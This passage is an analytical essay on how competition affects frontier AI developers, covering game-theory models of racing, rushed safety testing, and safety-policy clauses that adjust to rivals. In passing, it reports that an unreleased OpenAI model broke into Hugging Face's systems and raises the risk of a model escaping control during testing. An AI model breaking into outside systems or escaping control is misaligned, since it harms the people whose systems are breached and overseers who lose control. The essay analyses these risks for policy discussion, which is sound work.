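In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same gap as Schmidt between the pace of AI and the pace of government. But he wants government to catch up, whereas Schmidt wanted to keep it from slowing companies down. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can need to pass a law. He thinks the measures governments were then considering were at least a year behind the technology.

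Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency, and it supported the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Citing the Collingridge dilemma, Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed them and produced only paperwork. In his account, transparency would provide the evidence for a better law later.

He now thinks that evidence has arrived, particularly on cybersecurity. His essay proposes binding rules modelled on those for aviation. Outside testers would check every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents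 promptly.

The proposal is good evidence against the design claim at Anthropic, and fairly good evidence against the benefit claim, because a company that wanted to keep the public from deciding would be unlikely to ask for a government power to stop its own releases. It also doesn't fit the expectation that a developer would want clear rules for its customers and none for its own laboratory, since Amodei wants strict rules for frontier models and faster approval for drugs developed with them.

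Amodei's statement should be read with caution because he was writing for the public and Anthropic could benefit from regulation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies sometimes want the law to adopt their existing practices, which costs them little and makes competitors match them. Anthropic had published its own safety framework in 2023, two years before California required one.

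Anthropic's record on binding rules is also mixed. When California's legislature was considering a strict bill in 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments that would remove most pre-harm enforcement. After the sponsor accepted many of its requests, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. This fits Amodei's explanation that the risks were still unclear, but it would also fit a company that preferred strong rules to arrive later. Amodei writes that he and other safety advocates could see where the technology was going when most policymakers couldn't, and these same people advised against detailed rules.

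Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the democratic case more directly in an April 2026 USA Today column, *AI companies like mine have an obligation to you. Speak up*. He wrote that people should have a say in how the transition to advanced AI unfolds and that the industry had an urgent disclosure problem. He had assumed he understood how quickly AI moved, but when he returned in January from a few months of parental leave, the technology inside his own company had changed so much that he found it dizzying.

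If a founder could lose track that quickly, a newspaper reader has little chance of keeping up. Clark admitted this to the readers themselves, which would be odd if he relied on their ignorance. But the disclosure he had in mind was mainly about what companies "see coming". Anthropic could disclose that thoroughly and still publish nothing about its training data or computing power, the subjects on which it scored worst in the transparency index.

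### Does early release help the public decide?

OpenAI defends its speed by arguing that releasing models early, a practice it calls iterative deployment, gives the public more of a say. Altman set out the reasoning in an essay on OpenAI's website in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that introducing AI in a series of small steps lets people try each system, discover its faults, adjust and put regulation in place, whereas everyone would have to react at once if a developer worked in secret until it had something extremely powerful.

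History supports the argument. GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 without causing much public debate. ChatGPT was only somewhat more capable, but within months anyone could see for themselves that it wrote fluent essays and invented sources. European legislators revised the AI Act in response. If OpenAI had kept chatbots in its laboratory for another three years, the Act would probably have contained much less about such models.

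OpenAI had also tried releasing a model slowly. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news. It released larger versions over the next nine months while outside researchers tested, among other things, whether readers found the model's text credible. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had almost no revenue to protect then, so commercial pressure doesn't explain the staged release.

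A release helps the public decide only if people can study the model and their findings can still change what happens. GPT-2's staged release met the first condition well, since researchers had the weights of each version. It met the second only in part, because OpenAI could have stopped at any stage but would have made that decision alone.

Later models do worse on the first condition. Millions of users find plenty of faults by asking a chatbot their own questions, but they can't see rare failures that only thousands of repeated tests would reveal. OpenAI doesn't publish enough for others to repeat its tests. An early release teaches people most about faults that annoy them in daily use, and most users will never notice a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

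On the second condition, the Sora dispute went well for copyright owners, who got the default changed in three days. People who objected to realistic fake videos in general had no comparable chance, because OpenAI never treated the app's existence as an open question. Frequent releases make this condition harder to meet, because outside researchers often finish studying a model only after its successor is out.

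The doctrine also justifies less speed than OpenAI needs it to. It supports small steps between releases, such as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, which scored no better. But it gives no reason for capabilities to grow quickly, and faster growth makes each step larger unless releases also become more frequent. A developer could follow the doctrine literally by releasing a model every month while taking five years to make the progress its rivals make in one.

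It also does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, which may be well ahead of the ones the public is learning from. Altman acknowledged part of this problem in his essay, writing that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how quickly they increased computing power. Unlike a release, those measures would let outsiders act before a model exists.

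## How does competition push developers to go faster than they would choose?

Two imaginary companies, A and B, can illustrate the argument that competition forces developers to go faster. Each decides whether to race or hold back. The table gives their expected profits in billions of dollars, allowing for the chance that racing ends in disaster.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
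| **A races** | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. They both race and earn 1 each, although they would each have earned 3 by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

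Each company would most like to race while the other holds back, so neither is racing entirely against its will. A's chief executive could truthfully say that she would like everyone to slow down, and then speed up as soon as B slowed. Even being certain that B would hold back wouldn't stop her, because A would earn more by racing.

A fine might stop company A from racing. If the government charged any company $2 billion for racing, A would earn $2 billion by racing alone and lose $1 billion by racing alongside B, so it would do better to hold back whatever B did. Both companies would then hold back and earn $3 billion each instead of $1 billion, without paying the fine. A developer that hurries only because of its rivals should therefore welcome a common rule.

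### When trust matters

Now suppose that customers would leave a company that skipped tests its rival had carried out, so that racing alone earns 2 instead of 4. The other payoffs stay the same. A now earns more by matching B, whether B holds back or races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both what economists call equilibria, because neither company could gain by changing course alone.

A's decision now depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts the chance at 70 percent, it can expect to earn 2.1 billion dollars by holding back and 1.7 billion by racing, so it holds back. If it puts the chance at 30 percent, it can expect 0.9 billion by holding back and 1.3 billion by racing, so it races. The two options are equally good at 50 percent. If being left behind meant losing 3 billion dollars instead of earning nothing, A would hold back only if it put the chance above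 80 percent.

With these payoffs, two companies that both want to slow down can still race because each expects the other to race. This is what people usually mean by race dynamics. A credible promise or a reliable inspector could be enough to stop them, but if each company got a payoff of 4 by racing while the other slowed down, stopping them would require a penalty.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

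Taken literally, these answers suggest that both men would hold back if their rivals did. But they were speaking in public, and an executive whose payoff for racing alone is 4 could also call for a universal pause and then break it. We could tell which payoffs he faces only if we knew whether he would keep to the pause while his rivals did.

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, think the effect of competition depends on how dangerous the technology is compared with the profit from advancing it. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm keeps going whatever its rival does when the risk is low, but when the risk is high, it would stop if its rival did. In that case, the firms only have to coordinate in order to stop.

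*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper, models firms that can change their speed at any time. It assumes that safety research advances steadily and that the risk of disaster begins once the leading firm's capability goes beyond what that research can handle. Firms can race at full speed or "pace" by keeping capability in step with safety research. When the risk is low, two firms whose capabilities start level with safety research can't sustain pacing. When the risk is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last.

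Even a small advantage can keep a race going. In one example, a leader faces a rival that will race regardless. The leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. It chooses to race for a gain of only about 1.5 percent, even though two firms at the same level would both earn more by pacing together.

Firms in this middle range can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing, but only if they start early enough. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader races on, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime. Firms in the model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's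 losses.

### Three laboratories and one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development, which none of the above measures. Gan compares three competing laboratories with the same laboratories under a common rule.

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. He takes his starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI. Gan calls these figures illustrative and doesn't claim to have estimated the danger from any real laboratory.

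Each laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. The safety share is fixed, so each laboratory decides only how much computing power to use for capability research, and it decides once for the whole period.

Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. In the main version of Gan's analysis, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. But a slower laboratory also spends more months with each dangerous model, so if safety researchers learned nothing in that time, delay would only add to the risk.

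The three laboratories also compete for commercial leadership, which Gan assumes is worth as much as everything else the companies have at stake. If all three arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it. Arriving a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other raises a laboratory's chance to 55 percent, but it could still lose because customers might switch to a later model.

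Suppose three laboratories each have $100 billion at stake, and a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three. If one speeds up and adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, its expected loss rises by $1 billion, and so does each rival's. The laboratory weighs only its own loss against what it gains from speed, so it counts a third of the harm it does to the industry, or a fifth if there are five laboratories.

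Gan's model leaves out the interests of everyone outside the industry, even in its common rule, which sets the research share that maximizes the three companies' combined value. The public might prefer a slower pace if it also counted its own losses, or a faster one if it was impatient for new medicines.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
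|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, if speed didn't affect who won the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The laboratories still finish in under six years under the common rule, even though it looks almost like a ban on capability research. Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

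Even with extra safety research, racing laboratories face a high chance of catastrophe. If all three laboratories devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe under a common rule falls to 4.1 percent. When they race, it falls only to 53.6 percent, partly because they respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research. For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which calls for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

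Gan also works out what happens if one laboratory slows to the common-rule pace by itself. Its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point fall is large, though only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, and the laboratory gives up almost all of its chance of winning the prize. The model therefore supports developers' claim that slowing down alone would put them far behind, but not the claim that it would make no difference.

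### How much the prize has to explain

To separate the effects of the prize and the shared risk, Gan asks how much safety a laboratory gains from one more month of delay. He measures this in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

At racing speed, an extra month for all three laboratories would cut cumulative hazard by 0.083. Cumulative hazard is on a different scale from probability, so this would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 73 percent.

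Each month of delay also costs the companies about 0.25 percent of their value, because they discount future profits by 3 percent a year. If they decided together, they would accept another month of delay as long as it cut the hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points. A company deciding alone bears the same cost but counts only a third of the benefit, so it would wait only if the month cut the hazard by at least 0.75 percentage points.

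If these were the only considerations, the laboratories would keep slowing down until another month was worth just 0.75 points. Instead they race at a speed where it is worth 8.3, about eleven times as much. In Gan's model, the only other reason to hurry is the prize, so the contest has to supply the remaining 7.5 points. His formula for the smallest benefit that would persuade a laboratory to wait another month is:

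*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly loss from waiting. *κ*, the strength of the contest, is how quickly a head start improves a laboratory's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. With three laboratories, this gives 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × ½ = 8.25, which Gan rounds to 8.3. A fourth laboratory would raise the result to 10.6, because each laboratory would have one more rival to beat and would take even less of the risk into account.

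The prize therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between racing and coordination at that speed. Its share of the extra catastrophe risk is less clear, because it depends on what Gan changes first. If he first removes the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would save. If he first makes each laboratory count all the risk it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then saves only the last 27 points. The contest and the uncounted risk multiply each other's effects, because a laboratory that counts a third of the risk behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from a better chance at the prize.

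The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. At 10 percent, another month at racing speed is worth only 0.63 points, which is less than the 0.75 a laboratory would demand even without a prize, so laboratories would go at least as fast as racing speed with no contest.

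This matters for the pressure claim because many people in the field think the danger is much lower than 75 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff and so aren't directly comparable with his. An executive who thinks the risk is that low may hurry even without a rival because she thinks going fast is a good bet, especially if other people would bear most of the losses.

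### What the model cannot tell us about motives

Gan assumed, rather than observed, that laboratories race at 50 percent, and he chose the strength of the contest to produce that figure. His model therefore doesn't show that competition is responsible for it. He says the assumption largely determines the prize's share of the difference at racing speed. The 7.5 points are a remainder that he assigns to the prize because the laboratories in his model have no other motive.

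Real laboratories could have several reasons to hurry. An imaginary chief executive might release her AI system in March to get ahead of a vote on regulation in May, and each month she saved would be valuable to her for that reason. If she ran one of the laboratories in Gan's model, her wish to outrun regulation would raise its speed just as a prize would, and Gan would count it as part of the contest. The same would be true of investors' impatience or a founder's desire to be remembered as the first. Gan's model can show that competition can produce a dangerous race, which supports the claim that it pushes developers to go faster than they would choose, but the model can't show that competition drives the actual race.

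Developers' responses to a rule that slowed every laboratory would help show whether they are rushing because of competition or to outrun regulation. Such a rule would end the race between laboratories but give legislators more time, so a developer trying to outrun regulation would still have reason to oppose it.

Gan doesn't consider the second motive, the wish to outrun regulation, but his figures allow a rough calculation. If that wish accounted for the whole remainder, each month saved would have to be worth an extra 2.5 percent of a laboratory's value to explain the racing speed. Laboratories that agreed on a common speed would then choose 3.1 percent capability research, with a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. If the prize were their only extra motive, they would choose 0.06 percent, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

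So even companies that wanted to escape regulation could sincerely ask for a slowdown, because they also fear catastrophe and their rivals. But they would ask for a milder one, which is another reason to look at how much of a slowdown a developer accepts.

The model leaves out other things that could change the numbers. It doesn't let laboratories speed up midway after seeing a rival pull ahead, and it doesn't count the money they earn from customers during the takeoff period. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, 50 percent research is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. The exact figures are less believable than the direction of the results, which is that laboratories competing for a prize and sharing a risk have reason to go faster than they would under a rule that suited all of them.

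### Would openness between rivals help?

If frontier developers told each other more about their work, they might trust each other enough to slow down, or they might learn how close the race was and speed up even more. Economic models support both possibilities, mostly because they differ in what information developers share.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, examined what happens when teams know how capable their rivals are. In their model, each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works without disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 would have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

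Their formulas give the risk of disaster for two teams that would each find the other's victory as bad as a disaster, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either team's capability, both take every precaution and there is no risk. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both.

Public knowledge of the teams' capabilities is dangerous here because the leading team knows exactly how careful it can be and still win. If it leads by 0.1, a rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions, unless the leader cuts its own safety level to 0.1. The leader makes that cut and wins with a 90 percent chance of disaster. If it leads by 1 or more, it can win with complete safety. A team that knows only its own capability can't match its precautions to the gap, and a very capable team can be careful because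 it is probably ahead.

Openness can also reduce the risk in this model. If the teams mind losing only half as much and their capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 67 percent when each knows both. The risk is still lowest, at 50 percent, when neither team knows either capability, but that is no longer possible for frontier developers because they test their own models and anyone can look up their rivals' benchmark scores. Amodei also says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in this model the risk is highest when teams know the race is close.

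In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements. Their model can't include this effect because its teams make only one choice and have no way to reach agreements.

*Racing to Ruin* is about whether firms can find out that a rival has stopped. In its model, each of two firms advances until it stops for good, and the other learns of this after some delay. If there is no delay and each firm knows that the other is rational, both stop, because a firm considering a halt knows that its rival will see it and will stop too once the danger outweighs the extra profit.

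Stopping first is much less attractive when a rival would be slow to learn of it. The firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues, and the risk of disaster remains. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. This resembles the example of the two companies that earn 2 by racing alone, because each would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each firm suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever it sees. If trust is too low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping and racing are both possible. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and become less likely to as trust grows.

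When firms trust each other only moderately, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can make them more likely to keep racing. A firm that will soon learn its rival has stopped loses little by racing until it gets confirmation. Its rival can reason the same way, so both keep going while they wait for each other. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is even faster, because a rational rival will then soon follow.

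In one example, disaster would strike after one period on average if both firms kept racing, and each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive, the firms may both stop at once or may race forever. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An agreement to exchange slow and patchy information could therefore be worse than no exchange, though nobody knows where real developers fall on this scale.

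Jack Clark of Anthropic drew a simpler lesson in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that slowing AI would take both information sharing between companies and tools to verify what they share, and he compared this to nuclear arms control. He also quoted the warning about faster detection. Still, "trust, but verify" is safe advice only if the verification is fast enough for the level of trust.

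*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models how hidden progress makes restraint harder. Each firm keeps a new capability secret for a fixed time before deploying it, and a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can respond. If the risk is low, restraint fails however short the delay is. At intermediate levels of risk, it works only if the delay is short enough, and if the risk is high enough, it survives any delay.

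This result is awkward for a developer that keeps a powerful AI system inside the company because it seems too dangerous to release. Doing so may protect the public from misuse, but it also keeps rivals from seeing how far the developer has got. The developer could avoid this by reporting the system's capabilities without releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a system poses no risk until its developer deploys it, which is doubtful for a system that might escape control during testing.

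Gan goes furthest and considers laboratories that publish all their capability findings immediately. They then share a single frontier, so no laboratory can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances all three at once, so the balance between earlier profits and added shared risk is the same for one laboratory as for the whole industry. Each laboratory therefore slows to the common-rule pace, even without a rule.

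Gan describes full openness as an ideal. A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that research. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever a laboratory published. Ilya Sutskever had a similar worry in 2016. Full openness slows laboratories that all stand to lose from a catastrophe, but it could speed up someone who doesn't care about the risk.

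| Model | What rivals learn | What each developer can do | Effect of more openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Give up safety to get ahead | Usually more danger |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether a rival has stopped | Stop for good | Helps if trust is high or news is very fast, but can hurt in between |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How far a rival's hidden work has got | Speed up or slow down at any time | Makes restraint easier at intermediate risk |
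| Gan | All capability findings | Choose how much to spend on research | Slows laboratories to the common-rule pace |

Armstrong and colleagues and Gan disagree most about two developers that know they are exactly tied. For Armstrong and colleagues, this is the worst possible case, because each developer can win by being slightly less careful than the other, until neither takes any precautions. In Gan's open-source case, it is the best possible one, because the laboratories can't reduce the share they devote to safety or keep a discovery to themselves, so neither can get ahead. Real developers can reduce their safety work, and they can copy only some of each other's methods. Sharing capability findings while leaving safety to each company's discretion could therefore produce Armstrong's race instead of Gan's slowdown.

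Rivals could learn that a developer had slowed down without learning how its models work. They would mainly need to know how much computing power it was using for training, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on disclosing computing power in the 2025 transparency index, so even companies that say they would slow down together withhold some of the most useful evidence that they had. An independent inspector could check the figures in confidence and tell the other companies only whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit. This might slow the race, but the public would learn little.

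## What do developers do when a rival moves ahead?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had an unreleased chatbot, and many people considered it the world leader in AI research. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Google's search engine.

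Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the first users on 21 March. An advertisement for the launch showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) recounts that Google also put its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Demis Hassabis, and that its co-founder Sergey Brin returned to work full-time. By December 2023, Google's Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks. A few months later, Gemini depicted Vikings and Nazis as black, and Google's search summaries recommended glue as a pizza topping.

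Google mainly gave up its own judgment of when a product was ready. Pichai said in 2025 that the unreleased chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT. If Pichai is right, ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by months at most. But he was speaking almost three years later, and he had reason to play down how badly OpenAI had surprised him.

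Haste doesn't clearly explain all the faults either. The Viking images appeared more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and they came from an overdone attempt to stop the model from producing offensive images. Longer testing would probably have caught the problem, but a company with no rival could have made the same mistake.

### OpenAI's turn

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and on 1 December Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users by then, up from 450 million in July. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website had just fallen for the second time that year.

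Altman's memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI also put off new shopping features. Kahn and colleagues note that the company had been counting on several of these projects for revenue. OpenAI planned for the code red to last eight weeks, longer than its earlier ones, which had responded to threats such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

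GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo and about four weeks after GPT-5.1, which looks like a rushed reply to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied this, telling reporters that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red had helped with the release but hadn't set its date. Kahn (2025) notes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.2 before the memo, because selected customers had already been testing it for several weeks.

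Simo's answer doesn't rule out that Gemini 3 affected the date, since Gemini 3 came out almost two weeks before the code red. A company with a nearly finished model can easily bring its launch forward by a few weeks, and the gap before GPT-5.2 was one of the shortest between OpenAI's main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that it has followed its safety protocols. None of these reports suggests that OpenAI cut tests for GPT-5.2.

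The code red is good evidence that competition changes what a developer does. It came within two weeks of the rival's move and delayed projects that would have made money. Press accounts of the memo don't mention legislation. But Altman has also said that "you just don't let any competitor get oxygen", which makes it sound as if he would press on even if his rivals slowed down.

### One week for GPT-4o

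OpenAI's earlier launch of GPT-4o raises harder questions about safety. The company announced the model on 13 May 2024, about ten weeks after Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index and a day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week.

Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

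OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees, Futurism reported. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". In the Sun Journal's version, this person added that the team was rethinking its whole approach to testing.

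Both accounts could be true. A team can run every test on its list in a week and still have no time to investigate a surprising result. The party is more worrying than the single week of testing, because it suggests that OpenAI's leaders didn't expect the results to change the launch date. If no test result can delay a launch, testing mainly produces a record.

GPT-4o also received testing outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June, including about six weeks after the launch. Late findings could still affect the new voice mode, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, but they came too late for the text model that millions of people were already using.

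Competition is a plausible reason for the hurry, given the lost lead and Google's conference, but the reports attribute the date only to OpenAI's leadership. Former staff described a habit of putting products ahead of safety. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

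### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had again reduced its testing time, this time across its models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described the cut as going from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

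Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gives a technical reason for faster testing. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training than before, so it could release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It would rely on automated tests for every covered model and add slower "deep dives", such as expert studies, when it needed more evidence.

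That answer is partly fair, because GPT-4 was a much bigger step from its predecessor than most later models were, and a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But the framework describes the automated tests as proxies for dangerous abilities. One of the deep dives it lists is a laboratory study of biological risks, and recruiting volunteers, training them and watching them work at a bench takes at least a week. If evaluators get only days, they have to rely on the proxies or on older studies.

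Reasoning models alone also can't explain the shorter tests if OpenAI was rushing GPT-4o's tests in May 2024, because it didn't release its first reasoning model until that September.

### What the safety policies allow

Competition also appears in the rules that developers write for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with safety policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies typically require a developer to have certain safeguards before it releases or further trains a model that can do something dangerous.

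The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a developer can measure risk against a fixed historical standard or by how much risk its model adds to what is already out there. A fixed standard is consistent, but it could "handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards".

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 contains a clause for that situation. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements, on three conditions:

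- It judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI said the third condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Suppose two developers have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10 and a third has safeguards that rate 3. If all the conditions hold, the first two may both drop to 4 but no lower, because each has to stay above the laxest developer. The laxest developer's safeguards therefore set the floor for every company that has adopted such a clause. The first condition could prevent the drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition has been met.

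Having to confirm what a rival has done should make the clause hard to use, since developers disclose little. OpenAI complained in late 2026 that it had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). So secrecy between rivals makes it harder for OpenAI both to lower its standards under the clause and to trust that others are keeping theirs.

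The framework also takes rivals into account when OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, since one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to that decision. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases, though it may shorten or redact them.

The 2025 version was apparently still in force on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that day, applies the framework to the company's new model, Astra, and links to the April 2025 announcement. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI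 published the day it disclosed the rewrite, announces stricter safeguards and doesn't invoke the rival clause.

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. Its rules for accepting risk make no allowance for what rivals do. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or not deploy the model. Legal duties may therefore be harder to relax than voluntary ones, although OpenAI still decides how much risk is too much.

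A company can also escape a requirement by reading it narrowly. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity rating, without required protections against misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI replied that those protections were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act alone for long periods, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework uses that phrase to describe the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it calls for the protections in large-scale internal use without repeating the condition. The wording is ambiguous but favours the critics. Nobody in the dispute seems to have mentioned a rival.

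Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company would seldom have to pause.

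A promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise for those cases, though a defender could say that a careful developer achieves little by stopping while reckless ones carry on. The change fits the claim that developers are responding to competitive pressure better than the claim that they are following a deliberate strategy, especially since Amodei asked four months later for a law that would let the government block releases by every developer, including Anthropic.

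### An experiment with 172 pairs

These cases can't show how one company's conduct affects another's in general, and nobody can put real developers through the same race many times. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with people recruited online, each playing a company developing a technology. It analyses decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

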